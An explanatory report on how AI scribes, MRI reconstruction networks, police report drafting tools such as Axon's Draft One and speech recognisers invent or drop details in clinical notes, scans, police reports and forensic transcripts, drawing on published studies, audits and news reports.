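Speech recognisers can get drug names wrong. At OLVG, one turned the heart drug nebivolol into "patient rapporteert geen lol", Dutch for "patient reports no fun". A doctor is likely to notice that error, but some are less obvious. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared three commercial scribes on the same consultations and found that one replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet.

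The language model can add errors even when the transcript is correct. One of the three products, Scribe A, received written transcripts instead of audio, so speech recognition could not have caused its errors. Researchers confirmed at least one error in 60 of its 282 notes. Several notes stated a patient's sex when nobody had mentioned it. In one consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately replaced it with a wrist brace, but the note recorded the splint as applied.

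The other two products received audio, and both added physical examinations to notes of telephone calls. During one call, the clinician said an examination was impossible, yet the note's examination section described a rash. Clinical notes usually contain such a section, so a model trained on them probably tends to generate one.

Fox and colleagues also found that scribes replaced unintelligible speech with guesses. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible. The note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. In another consultation, the patient's name was inaudible and the scribe supplied "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

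In a case from England, the loss of one word passed through these steps. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reported it from a warning by Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. A test result read "null demyelination", meaning the test had found no damage to the protective coating of the nerves. An AI scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told of a kind of damage that underlies multiple sclerosis.

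If the doctor read this result aloud in a 1,000-word consultation and the recogniser missed "null", the word error rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. The language model would then receive a transcript that reported demyelination, and comparing the note with the transcript would reveal no discrepancy. If the recogniser kept the word but the language model dropped it, the same comparison could catch the error. Either way, the doctor would see a grammatical sentence about a real disease.

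The last safeguard is the clinician's review. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes users responsible for checking notes before adding them to a record. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, describes how such a check failed at a London practice. The tool, Annie, summarises incoming documents rather than recording consultations. Around the time a man in his twenties went to hospital with tonsillitis, an Annie summary in his record listed type 2 diabetes and "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", and gave the address of a "Health Hospital" in "Health City".

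A staff member noticed the errors and began to correct them, but got distracted and saved the original version. The man later received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening. A nurse taking his blood questioned the diagnosis, and they found the summary in his notes. According to Stanciuc, patients are often the ones who notice scribes' errors too.

### How often scribes invent content

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province had approved 20 AI scribes for purchase by health-care providers. Each vendor had processed the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals had assessed the notes. Nine of the 20 scribes added findings or treatment steps that nobody had mentioned, such as a referral for therapy or the statement "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor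 prescribed, and 17 missed key details about mental health in at least one test.

The figures are shares of vendors, not of notes, and the assessors did not grade severity. The assessors also did not watch the vendors produce their notes. The Auditor General warned that vendors could have run the recordings several times or edited the results, in which case the scribes may perform worse in practice. Accuracy made up 4 percent of a vendor's score, while the vendor's presence in Ontario made up 30 percent. A vendor could score zero on accuracy and still win approval.

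Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied real visits at the University of California, Davis. In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts. They defined a hallucination as inaccurate information that the AI had made up and nobody had discussed, and found hallucinations in 41 drafts (11.5 percent). They rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could cause if left uncorrected. Nine drafts (2.5 percent) had hallucinations rated 4 or 5. Across all error types, those rated 4 or 5 included a false statement that a patient had diabetes and an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain.

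The physicians had volunteered for the pilot and judged the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, so they may have missed plausible invented content. The vendor had editing data for 960 notes, and physicians had left 143 of the drafts, or 14.9 percent, unchanged.

Fox and colleagues found a higher error rate with a more intensive search. They ran 142 consultations, none with real patients, through the three products. Some were published recordings of clinicians with actors, and the researchers wrote others. A language model went through the 565 notes twelve times and flagged 5,898 possible errors important enough to check. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one using the transcript, and a third decided when they disagreed. The 618 errors that survived affected 177 notes, or 31.3 percent. Excluding invented names, sexes and dates, some of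 which a connected patient record might have prevented, the share was 24.8 percent.

This rate includes errors other than invented content. Additions made up 29 percent of the confirmed errors and omissions 23 percent. Another 33 percent misstated something that was discussed, such as recording a planned heart tracing as done. The researchers graded about three-quarters of the errors as critical, meaning they could plausibly change treatment or affect safety, but the earlier filters had already removed many minor errors.

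The number of confirmed errors depends heavily on the standard of proof. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of proposed errors it confirmed rose from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. Depending on the standard, between 28 and 97 percent of the notes in their sample contained a confirmed error. Two clinicians checked 33 of the confirmed errors and upheld 32. But they also upheld all 13 of the proposed errors that the model had rejected and the researchers had mixed in. Either the strict standard misses many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error.

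Hallucination rates also depend on whether they are counted per sentence or per note. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor-affiliated study by Asgari and colleagues (2025), in which doctors found hallucinations in 1.47 percent of 12,999 sentences. If such errors are independent, a 20-sentence note has a 26 percent chance of containing at least one. Doctors' own notes also contain unsupported statements. Fox and colleagues cite another vendor study, by Palm and colleagues (2025), in which reviewers reported hallucinations in 31 percent of AI notes and 20 percent of physicians' notes for the same visits.

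### Time saved and time to check

AI scribes can benefit clinicians. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 238 physicians at UCLA, who used Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or neither for two months. Nabla reduced the time spent writing notes by 9.5 percent compared with the control group, while DAX made no clear difference. Survey scores suggested less burnout with both tools, although the researchers want larger trials to confirm this. The physicians said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" and reported one mild adverse event. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the most common inaccuracies were omissions and wrong pronouns.

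The time saved is small. Nabla users cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, but the control group, which had no scribe, cut theirs by 18, a difference of 23 seconds. Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, estimated a larger saving at a Melbourne hospital, about 7.1 hours over 248 notes, or 1.7 minutes each. They calculated this from average reading and typing speeds rather than by timing the doctors, and they did not measure hallucinations.

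Under the Melbourne estimate, a doctor has time to read each draft once, but not to compare it with the recording. Replaying two minutes of audio for each note would use up all the time saved. Keeping the audio is therefore most useful if software can direct the doctor to the few doubtful passages, or if someone later disputes a particular sentence. Meijer and de Jong estimated that their scribe cut documentation time by about 30 percent, but they found it unsafe to skim the drafts as they would a junior doctor's notes.

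### Scans reconstructed from incomplete measurements

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can produce invented content in a different way. An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies: low frequencies capture broad variations in brightness, and high frequencies capture fine detail. A computer converts these measurements into a picture. Collecting a full set takes time, and the patient has to lie still throughout. A shorter scan measures only some of the frequencies, and a neural network trained on complete scans can supply the rest.

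The missing frequencies create another one-to-many problem. A row of four pixels with values 50, 50, 50, 50 differs from one with values 80, 20, 80, 20 only in its finest frequency. If the scanner skips that frequency, its measurements fit both rows exactly. A network that has learned what tissue usually looks like may then add a structure or smooth one away.

In the fastMRI challenges, NYU Langone Health and Facebook's AI researchers gave teams incomplete data from scans and kept the complete versions. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley et al., 2021) describes invented features in several teams' brain images. One image, made from about a quarter of the data, showed a false blood vessel. Another, made from about an eighth, had a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft. Muckley and colleagues considered such features especially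 dangerous when they imitate normal anatomy. Networks can also remove features. *Addressing the False Negative Problem of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models* (Cheng et al., 2020) notes that networks tended to miss small, rare features, such as tears in knee cartilage.

A false vessel covers few pixels, so it barely changes a score averaged over the whole image, just as omitting the word "null" barely changes a word error rate. *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* (Bhadra et al., 2021) proposed a more specific test. It separates the part of an image that the measurements determine from the part they leave open, and maps the errors in each. The test requires the true image, so developers can use it to evaluate a method, but radiologists cannot use it to check a patient's scan.

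The raw measurements a hospital keeps cannot show whether a doubtful detail is real if the scanner never measured the relevant frequencies. A second, complete scan can settle the question if the patient's condition has not changed.

### When notes and scans become evidence

In a malpractice case, the clinical note is often the main record of what a doctor asked, found and advised. People who claim disability benefits or compensation for an injury rely on notes and scans to show when a condition began and how severe it is. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) describes the concern that hard-to-detect errors in notes could lead to medical mistakes and lawsuits.

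Several of the errors Fox and colleagues found would matter in such cases. An invented examination could make it look as if a doctor had seen a patient in person when the patient had only telephoned. In one consultation, the patient reported inflamed knees and the clinician found swelling and redness, but the note recorded that the patient had neither. An insurer could use that note against an injury claim. In another consultation, a patient said that the pain "started yesterday", and the scribe wrote a calendar date based on the day the researchers ran the test. A wrong date could place an injury before or after the accident that supposedly caused it.

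American federal courts can admit records that an organisation keeps as part of its regular work, even though they are out-of-court statements. The opposing side can object by showing that the source of the information or the method of preparation makes the record untrustworthy. Playing the recording would be the most direct way to show this for a disputed sentence in a scribe's note.

The London patient could disprove his false diagnoses because other medical records contradicted them. A false account of what a patient said or did is harder to disprove, because a blood test can rule out diabetes but can't show what someone told her doctor. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a woman who agreed to AI transcription and later found a false statement about drug use in a medical letter.

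## Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Some police departments now use software, much like an AI scribe, that drafts an officer's report from body-camera audio. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024), a police report is often the only official account of an incident. Prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges work from it.

### The officer who turned into a frog

In December 2025, the Utah television station FOX 13 reported in *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* that AI software had written in a police report that a Heber City officer turned into a frog. Sergeant Rick Keel explained that the software had picked up *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. "That's when we learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports," he said. The story spread in January 2026, when Axios retold it in *How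 AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog*.

Heber City was testing two products. Draft One comes from Axon, which also makes Tasers and body cameras, and Code Four comes from a startup founded by two 19-year-olds who had left MIT. FOX 13 describes Code Four right after the frog story and mentions Draft One later, but does not link either to the error. Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog Is Making...* attributes the error to Draft One without giving a source.

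The report may not have come from Heber City. The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) reports that police chief Parker Sever told the city council a frog story in late October, about a week before his department's trial began. He had heard it from his son-in-law, who works for the police in West Jordan, another Utah city. In Sever's version, the film was "Harry Potter" and the report also mentioned a magic book that granted wishes. KSL's *AI revolution* implies that West Jordan was trying Draft One. The most likely explanation is that Draft One produced the sentence in West Jordan and the story was later attributed to Heber City, but this evidence is indirect, and there may have been two incidents.

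In either version, the speech recogniser may have worked correctly, since the film's dialogue was on the recording. The error arose when the software treated the film's story as something that had happened to the officer. The sentence is still a hallucination, because the recording does not support it.

### From microphone to signature

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how a recording becomes a report. When the officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and a speech recogniser, Auto-Transcribe, turns it into text. Five minutes later, the officer can request a draft. The officer chooses one or more recordings, enters the type of incident and picks a length, from about 200 to 800 words. The software suggests details that seem to be missing, and the officer can type or dictate notes.

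A large language model then writes a narrative from the transcript and the notes, by default in the first person and in the officer's voice. In 2024, the ACLU identified this model as OpenAI's GPT-4. Where a detail is missing, the model leaves a bracketed INSERT prompt for the officer to fill in. After editing, the officer types their name under a statement that the report is "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events". Draft One does not use the video images, but Code Four uses both sound and video.

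Errors can enter during transcription. Axon (2026) reports that Auto-Transcribe averages 80 percent accuracy on public safety recordings and reaches the high 90s when the sound is clear. At 80 percent, a 1,000-word transcript has about 200 wrong words. Axon tells users not to treat a transcript as a "source of truth" until a person has verified it, but an officer can request a draft report before anyone has verified the transcript.

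Auto-Transcribe can also attribute words to the wrong speaker. It starts a new paragraph when it detects a change of voice, and Axon acknowledges that its speaker assignments may be inaccurate. The transcript screen hides speaker labels by default. Suppose an officer asks two people standing by a car about a bag, and one of them says "It's mine". If the transcript attributes those words to the other person, the draft will report a false admission, but the word error rate will be zero because every word is correct.

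Axon advises officers in noisy places to repeat what people tell them, because the camera "always hears your words best". It also advises officers who can translate to do so aloud. Both practices give the speech recogniser clearer audio, but the transcript then depends partly on the officer's version of what the other person said.

The language model can add errors even when the transcript is perfect, because it has to turn talk into a sequence of events. If an officer shouts "Show me your hands!" at a driver, the recording shows that the officer gave the order, but not whether the driver obeyed. A model that has learned how such stories usually continue may still write that he refused.

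An Axon representative told Police Magazine that the model's "creativity" setting was "turned down to zero". This probably refers to temperature, the randomness setting described earlier. A setting of zero prevents random embellishment, but the most probable next word may still come from patterns the model learned in training instead of from the transcript.

### "Reached toward" and "reached into"

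Suppose a driver leans across his car during a traffic stop and the officer says, "He's reaching toward the glovebox." A passing lorry partly drowns out "toward". In the speech recogniser's training data, "reaching into" is three times as common as "reaching toward", so the priors are 0.75 for "into" and 0.25 for "toward". The remaining audio fits "toward" twice as well. The scores are 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 for "into" and 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 for "toward", which gives "into" a probability of 0.6. The recogniser therefore transcribes the word as "into", and the draft report records that the driver reached into the glovebox.

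If the police later find a pistol in the glovebox, the difference between "reached into" and "reached toward" matters. "Reached into" suggests that the driver had opened the glovebox and could have touched the gun, which could help a prosecutor prove possession or an officer justify drawing a weapon. "Reached toward" is consistent with a closed glovebox and a driver looking for his registration papers.

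Anyone can tell that the frog is an error without playing the recording, but "reached into the glovebox" is an ordinary phrase in a police report. In Sever's department, a supervisor and then the records staff read each report after the officer signs it, and Sever expects these checks to catch faulty reports. Because none of these readers was at the traffic stop, they would have to watch the footage to find the glovebox error.

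Even an officer who was at the scene may not remember exactly where the driver's hand was, and so may miss an error about it in the draft. David Ferguson, who heads Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers, told The Park Record that a draft could also alter an officer's memory, so that the officer later testifies to the software's account.

Until he reached the frog, Sever thought the report "really looks like an officer wrote it". If the television had been showing a crime drama, the same mistake could have added a threat or a gun to the report, and he might have had no reason to doubt it.

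A draft can also include true details that the officer has forgotten. Fortune (2024) described an Oklahoma City sergeant who praised a draft as "100% accurate". The draft included another officer's remark about the colour of the suspects' car, which the sergeant did not remember hearing. The software may well have recovered something useful, but he would have had to replay the recording to confirm it.

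### What Axon's safeguards check

Axon promotes Draft One mainly as a way to save time. In its product sheet, *Draft One*, the company calculates that eight officers who each save an hour per shift give their department the equivalent of another eight-hour shift. It also promises clearer and more consistent reports. Officers in Heber City largely agreed. Keel said he was saving six to eight hours a week with Code Four, and another sergeant thought Draft One's reports had more detail than his own. By May 2026, the department was using AI to write reports, according to KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026), which does not name the product. Sever said reports that used to take an hour now took about ten minutes and were better than what officers had written before.

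As a safeguard, Axon blocks the use of Draft One by default for felonies and for incidents in which the officer made an arrest, although a department can lift either restriction. The officer reports whether the incident involved a felony or an arrest, and the software logs any changes to those answers after a block.

The INSERT prompts mark missing details. Axon says it instructs the model to use them when the report needs a detail that isn't available to the model, partly to reduce hallucination. This works if the model detects that something is missing. In the glovebox example, the transcript already contains the word "into", so there is no gap to mark.

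Departments can also set Draft One to insert deliberate errors, which the officer must remove before submitting the report. One of Axon's examples is "The international spy network was revealed to be a group of highly trained squirrels." Like the frog, an error this obvious shows whether the officer has read the draft, but the officer can remove it without checking the recording. Inserting a subtler error, such as changing "toward" to "into", would be a harder test, and the software could still block the report until the officer corrected it.

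Another optional setting requires officers to change between 10 and 40 percent of the words. Moving words around counts as a change, so an officer can meet the requirement without correcting anything. Officers can also copy up to half of a draft in small pieces before the software prompts them to sign.

Draft One can show the transcript and video beside the draft, which makes checking easier. However, when a department creates a new user role, the default permissions let people in that role read transcripts and use Draft One but not play the recordings. Unless an administrator changes this, they cannot check the draft against the audio. An officer who spends ten minutes on a report also has no time to replay a half-hour stop, though that is long enough to read a 500-word draft more than once.

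The sheriff's office in Summit County, near Heber City, tried Draft One with six deputies for 90 days and left on the setting that inserts deliberate errors. Sergeant Skyler Talbot said the office considered the setting essential, but it reduced the time saved, and the office decided not to buy the product. Heber City had the setting turned off, and Sever told The Park Record that he hadn't known about it. Axon's chief executive has said that most departments leave it off, according to a report quoted by Techdirt.

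### Accuracy on police recordings

Outside researchers have tested other speech recognisers on police audio. In *Towards AI-Driven Policing*, Srbinovska, Srbinovska and colleagues (2025) processed body-camera footage from Rochester, New York, using one program to separate the speakers, Whisper to transcribe them and a language model to summarise the transcript. Whisper did well on routine traffic stops, but in chaotic scenes, with shouting or loud background noise, it repeated phrases and missed important details.

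The program that separated the speakers coped with two people but struggled when three or more talked at once. In recordings longer than about half an hour, it often began to confuse the speakers. Because the microphone was worn on the officer's chest or shoulder, it captured the officer more clearly than the civilians. Errors are therefore likely to be more common in the civilian's side of a disputed conversation.

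The researchers compared two of Whisper's smaller versions on 20 recordings. Transcripts from the "small" version averaged 549 repeated lines, and those from the even smaller "base" version averaged 458.5. Between 34 and 40 percent of the words in one version's transcript were missing from the other's. The researchers had no reference transcripts, so these figures don't measure accuracy. Separating the speakers into individual tracks may have increased the repetition, since each track is nearly silent while someone else talks, and Whisper tends to invent text during silence. The researchers concluded that people needed to check and correct the transcripts.

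Better measurements exist for police radio, although its short, noisy, code-filled messages are harder to transcribe than much body-camera audio. Srivastava, Chou and colleagues collected 62,080 human-transcribed messages from Chicago for *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (2024). Molloy, Miller and colleagues used 25,893 recordings from Baltimore in *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data* (2026).

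| Study | Recogniser | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues, Chicago | Whisper large-v2 | 50.0% |
| Srivastava and colleagues, Chicago | Whisper large-v3 | 50.8% |
| Srivastava and colleagues, Chicago | NeMo model after training on police radio | 27.3% |
| Molloy and colleagues, Baltimore | Whisper large-v2 | 48.2% |
| Molloy and colleagues, Baltimore | Whisper large-v3 | 60.1% |
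| Molloy and colleagues, Baltimore | Qwen-asr-1.7B | 67.5% |

People found the Chicago messages difficult too. When two people transcribed the same audio, their versions typically differed by 26 to 29 percent. The transcribers marked a span as unintelligible if they were less than 50 percent sure of it, and about 13 percent of messages contained at least one such span. They disagreed about where to use this mark more often than about any single word.

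On one set of Chicago messages, for every 100 words in the reference transcript, the two versions of Whisper inserted 14.0 and 16.5 words and left out 11 to 16. NeMo models, before any training on police radio, inserted only 2.8 to 5.5 words per 100 but left out 17 to 34. Not every inserted word is a hallucination, but Whisper apparently guessed more often, while the NeMo models more often left words out.

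In Baltimore, Molloy and colleagues found that Whisper systematically missed police vocabulary, such as the numbers in radio codes and "adam", which stands for the letter A. They tested a way to correct for this when counting words across a large archive. For example, Whisper might find "gun" 20 times per 1,000 recordings, both in the archive and in a sample that people have also transcribed. If the people find it 50 times per 1,000 in that sample, the method adds the missing 30 to the archive's rate, for an estimate of 50.

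Combining Whisper's transcripts with human transcripts of a fifth of the recordings gave statistically valid estimates for 56.2 percent of police keywords, compared with 43.0 percent for Whisper alone and 27.2 percent for the human sample alone. Such estimates could help a researcher compare how often officers mention guns in different districts, but they can't show whether an officer said "gun" in a particular recording, which a court would need to know.

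### Keeping the first draft

In September 2024, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept reports written with the help of AI. It was concerned that officers would certify false statements without noticing them.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, focused on whether anyone could later tell what the software had written. Draft One did not keep its original drafts, and EFF concluded that there was "no meaningful way to audit" its use. Axon maintains that its safeguards make the use of AI "visible at every stage". Its logs record who requested a draft, when, and from which recordings, but not which sentences came from the software and which from the officer.

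State legislators have addressed both the disclosure of AI use and the retention of first drafts. Utah's Senate Bill 180, which took effect in May 2025, requires a police report written wholly or partly with generative AI to include a disclaimer and the author's certification that he or she checked it. The bill did not require departments to keep the first draft. California's Senate Bill 524, which took effect in January 2026, requires disclosure and the officer's signature, and requires departments to keep the first draft as long as they keep the final report.

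Axon's guide now describes a setting that retains original drafts. The company scheduled the setting for December 2025 to support "new legislation". It is off by default, which Axon says prevents departments from storing drafts before updating their own rules.

A first draft can help show where a disputed phrase came from. If the draft of the glovebox report has "reached toward" and the final version has "reached into", the officer made the change. If both have "into", a lawyer can check the transcript for the word and then listen to the recording.

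If the word "into" is in the draft but not in the transcript, the model may have invented it, or the officer may have added it in notes typed or dictated before the draft. Draft One logs that an officer supplied notes but does not keep the notes themselves.

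## Machine transcripts of police interviews and covert recordings

A police report gives an officer's account of what people said, whereas a transcript is supposed to give their own words. In England and Wales, police record interviews with suspects, and a clerk then produces a written record. The recording is technically the evidence, but courts often rely on the written record without hearing the audio, as Harrington (2023) explains in *Incorporating automatic speech recognition methods into the transcription of police-suspect interviews*. The clerks get little or no training and summarise long stretches to save time. In one example, three clerks recorded an unanswered question as "no response", "no audible reply" and "defendant remained silent".

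Covert recordings are often so indistinct that a jury cannot follow them without a transcript. Police officers working on the case often write the transcript. Speech recognition software could save time in transcribing both covert recordings and police interviews, but a purpose-built recorder in an interview room captures speech much more clearly than a microphone hidden under a car seat.

### Guesses in a quiet room

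Harrington and colleagues studied thirteen men chatting in a quiet room about hobbies, religion and their home towns. Even so, about 65 minutes of their speech contained the 69 unintelligible spans mentioned earlier, and CrisperWhisper produced words for 57 of them (83 percent) instead of marking them as unintelligible. Some of those words may be right, but nobody can confirm them by listening.

In *CrisperWhisper*, Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag (2024) try to reduce hallucination with a version of Whisper that transcribes speech verbatim and gives accurate start and end times for each word. They then delete any text that lasts less than 50 milliseconds. On the AphasiaBank recordings for which Whisper had invented text, CrisperWhisper produced no harmful hallucinations, but it got stuck in repetition loops on ten.

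The 50-millisecond rule is meant to remove text invented while nobody is speaking. The software presumably assigns such text almost no time because there is no speech to match it to. The thirteen men averaged between 4.8 and 6.4 syllables per second, or roughly 155 to 210 milliseconds per syllable. A wrong word in place of a mumbled syllable would be matched to that syllable and last about as long, so the rule would keep it.

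Harrington and colleagues found only one error that resembled a hallucination, a fifteen-word utterance that CrisperWhisper transcribed twice. The developers' changes may partly explain this, but the linguists did not run ordinary Whisper for comparison. They had also cut the other speaker out of each extract, which probably removed many of the long pauses in which Whisper tends to invent text. A recogniser can almost stop inventing sentences and still fail to mark unintelligible speech, because avoiding inventions mainly requires it to detect that nobody is speaking, while marking unintelligible speech requires it to detect that somebody is speaking and that the words cannot be recovered. The developers have since released CrisperWhisper 2.0, which the study did not test.

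The linguists counted 1,341 errors in the speech they could make out, affecting about 10 percent of the content. Substitutions made up 59 percent of the errors, deletions 37 percent and insertions 4 percent. The linguists excluded all 69 unintelligible spans, and with them the software's 57 guesses, because those spans have no agreed wording to score against. A WER calculated this way would be the same whether the software guessed at every unintelligible span or marked every one as unintelligible.

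The linguists judged that 88.5 percent of the substitutions did not keep the original meaning. Many of these would do little damage, because about half of all substitutions made no sense in context and a reader would probably notice them. For example, "Gurmukhi", the script used for Punjabi, became "good monkey". The plausible but wrong substitutions described earlier are more worrying. They made up 26.5 percent of the total, or about 210 errors, one for every 19 seconds of speech.

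In 17 places, CrisperWhisper swapped one pronoun for another in an otherwise correct passage, as when "both of us" became "both of you". In a police interview, that swap could make it seem that the speaker wasn't at the scene of a crime. CrisperWhisper also transcribed names inconsistently. It got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16 but elsewhere turned it into "Brazil" or "profile", so a name that is correct on one page of a transcript may be wrong on the next.

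The software also left out one eleven-second stretch of about 50 words that the linguists could understand. A gap in such a transcript may therefore mean no speech, unintelligible speech, or intelligible speech that the software missed.

### Why one speaker had a third of his words wrong

Error rates varied widely between the men. In a companion study of the same recordings, *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition performance* (Wormald and Harrington, 2026), the average WER was 9.88 percent, with a range from 3.06 to 32.39 percent. Nine of the thirteen men had rates between 6 and 8.5 percent. The highest rate was for a man the study calls Matthew, whose transcript contained 399 errors, almost 30 percent of the total.

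Speed alone does not explain Matthew's result. He spoke quickly, at 6.0 syllables per second, but Nihal, who had the fewest errors, spoke nearly as fast, at 5.7. Nihal pronounced his words precisely, whereas Matthew moved his mouth and tongue less, so he blurred or dropped many sounds. Matthew also often repeated words or broke off in the middle of them. CrisperWhisper correctly transcribed 93 percent of the "uh"s and "um"s in the recordings, but only 30 to 56 percent of the repeated and broken-off words, depending on the type.

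The combination of blurred sound and broken-off sentences is especially hard for a recogniser. Blurred sounds make it rely more on predicting words from their context, which is harder when a sentence breaks off and restarts. Harrington's *Written evidence (POL0002)*, submitted to a House of Lords committee, gives an example from similar material. A speaker said "He does a cooki- he does cooking now", and the software wrote "He does a cookie. He is cooking now."

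Wormald and Harrington consider Matthew's speech close to the limit of what anyone could expect a recogniser to handle. He was sitting in a quiet room with a good microphone, so a police force can't judge from the quality of its equipment alone whether software will transcribe an interview accurately.

### Accents in mock police interviews

Harrington's 2023 study used recordings in which young men played suspected drug traffickers answering an interviewer's questions. She took 32 short utterances, half from two speakers of standard southern English and half from two speakers with West Yorkshire accents. She ran each through transcription services from Amazon, Google and Rev, once as recorded and once with added noise.

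Amazon's service did best. For the southern speakers, its WER was 13.9 percent on the clean recordings and 15.4 percent with noise. For the Yorkshire speakers, it was 19.2 and 26.4 percent. Across all three services, the difference between accents was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only two speakers of each. The accents differed more clearly in the kinds of error, which were mostly dropped words for the southern speakers and more often replaced words for the Yorkshire speakers. In the noisy recordings, Amazon replaced 5 nouns, verbs and other content words for the southern speakers and 29 for the Yorkshire speakers.

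Many of the replacements resulted from pronunciation. One Yorkshire speaker said "haircut" without the "h" and with a northern vowel in "cut", and Amazon's system transcribed it as "airport". It also turned "muddy" into "moody" and "staff" into "stuff". The prior for the right word may not have been low in these cases. A recogniser learns how each word usually sounds from its training recordings, and if most of the speakers in them have southern accents, it will underestimate how well "muddy" explains what a Yorkshire speaker said. This makes the likelihood wrong, and a clearer recording would not fully correct it.

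Accent also seems to explain one of the poorer results in the 2026 recordings. Jake, from Bradford, shortened or dropped "the", as some Yorkshire speakers do, and his transcript had a word error rate above 14 percent. But transcripts of the speakers with Punjabi backgrounds had fewer errors on average than the others, so a speaker's demographic group did not reliably predict the error rate.

The same software may make more errors in real interviews than the 2023 rates suggest, because Harrington left out nearly all names and any passages with false starts or several repetitions. Newer recognisers make fewer errors overall. Harrington and colleagues report that the best systems on a public leaderboard had an average error rate of about 4.4 percent on 25 November 2026. The top system's error rate was about 2 percent on read speech and 5 to 12 percent on spontaneous speech.

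### A band rehearsal in place of a covert recording

Researchers usually cannot establish what people said in a real covert recording, so they test software on substitutes. Loakes (2022), in *Does Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) Have a Role in the Transcription...*, used 44 seconds of a band rehearsal that one of the musicians had streamed from an iPhone. Four people talk at a distance from the phone, over one another and over the instruments. Loakes had access to the video, and one of the speakers checked the 116-word reference transcript. One transcription service returned only an error message. Another, Descript, transcribed only three words, "yes", "yeah" and "okay".

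Loakes also tested a forced aligner, a program that matches each word of an existing transcript to a time in the recording. Although she gave it the correct transcript, it placed the words "from the top" over drumming and laughter. The program finds the best-fitting place for the words it is given, whether or not they are in the recording. A transcript that lines up with a waveform on a courtroom screen may therefore look confirmed even if nobody has checked the words.

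In 2023, Loakes tested eight newer systems on the same recording, some of them more than once. Whisper did best, with a word error rate of 50 percent in June, according to *Automatic speech recognition and the transcription of indistinct forensic audio* (Loakes, 2024). A second Whisper test in August, on the same uncompressed file, produced more words but a slightly higher error rate. Loakes used Whisper through another company's app both times, so the higher error rate may have come from a change in the app, a change in Whisper or random variation between runs.

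An earlier test, in March, shows that the transcript with the lowest error rate is not necessarily the safest. Whisper then wrote only 21 of the 116 words, all of them correct, for an error rate of 82 percent. In June it got 58 words right, almost three times as many, but it also wrote 22 wrong words that could mislead a reader. The March transcript has no wrong words, but it omits the three men entirely and has no marks to show that anyone else was speaking.

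Some of the wrong text was fluent. One musician asked about "another big drum fill", and in August Whisper transcribed this correctly from the uncompressed file. From a compressed copy, it wrote "What about not being comfortable with my weight?" Another system, Sonix, turned a question about a hand signal into "How are you gonna go through this with the High Court, huh?" That sentence might look relevant in a criminal case. Sonix had warned that its accuracy might be low, but the warning applied to the whole file and didn't identify which sentences were unreliable.

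Harrington's evidence to the House of Lords describes a similar error in a phone recording of friends in a noisy pub. A commercial speech recogniser transcribed "dragon curry" as "drug coverage", possibly because the latter is a common phrase in American discussions of health insurance. An investigator who reads the phrase in a transcript from a drugs case could easily take it as a reference to illegal drugs.

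These tests are more than three years old, so the 50 percent figure may not be the current limit. But poor audio remains difficult. On the Baltimore police radio recordings described earlier, every recogniser that Molloy and colleagues compared, including a recent one from Qwen, had a WER of at least 48 percent.

### What people write when they cannot hear

For comparison, Loakes reports that Fraser and colleagues (2023) gave 40 human transcribers a section of the same rehearsal recording. The best 11 got between 50 and 62 percent of it right. If that section was about as difficult as the one Whisper transcribed, Whisper's best attempt matched the weakest of those 11 and did at least as well as the other 29. Loakes considers a transcript only half correct to be unusable in court, but most of the human transcripts would also fail that standard.

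Software now recognises speech better than people do in some kinds of noise. Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, compared native British English listeners with Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser from Meta. They played sentences in steady noise and pub noise, some spoken through a cotton face mask. Whisper large-v3 beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it matched them. The sentences were hard to predict, so context alone does not explain Whisper's accuracy.

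Human listeners and the speech recognition systems made different mistakes, though. *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, the University of Zurich's summary of the study, explains that listeners tended to write down fragments of what they had heard without trying to account for every word. In the hardest conditions, wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish. Whisper usually wrote complete, grammatical sentences and was more likely to "fill in the gaps" with entirely wrong content. Gibberish at least alerts a reader to a problem, and a fragment shows roughly how much the listener caught. Whisper's complete sentences don't show which words were guesses.

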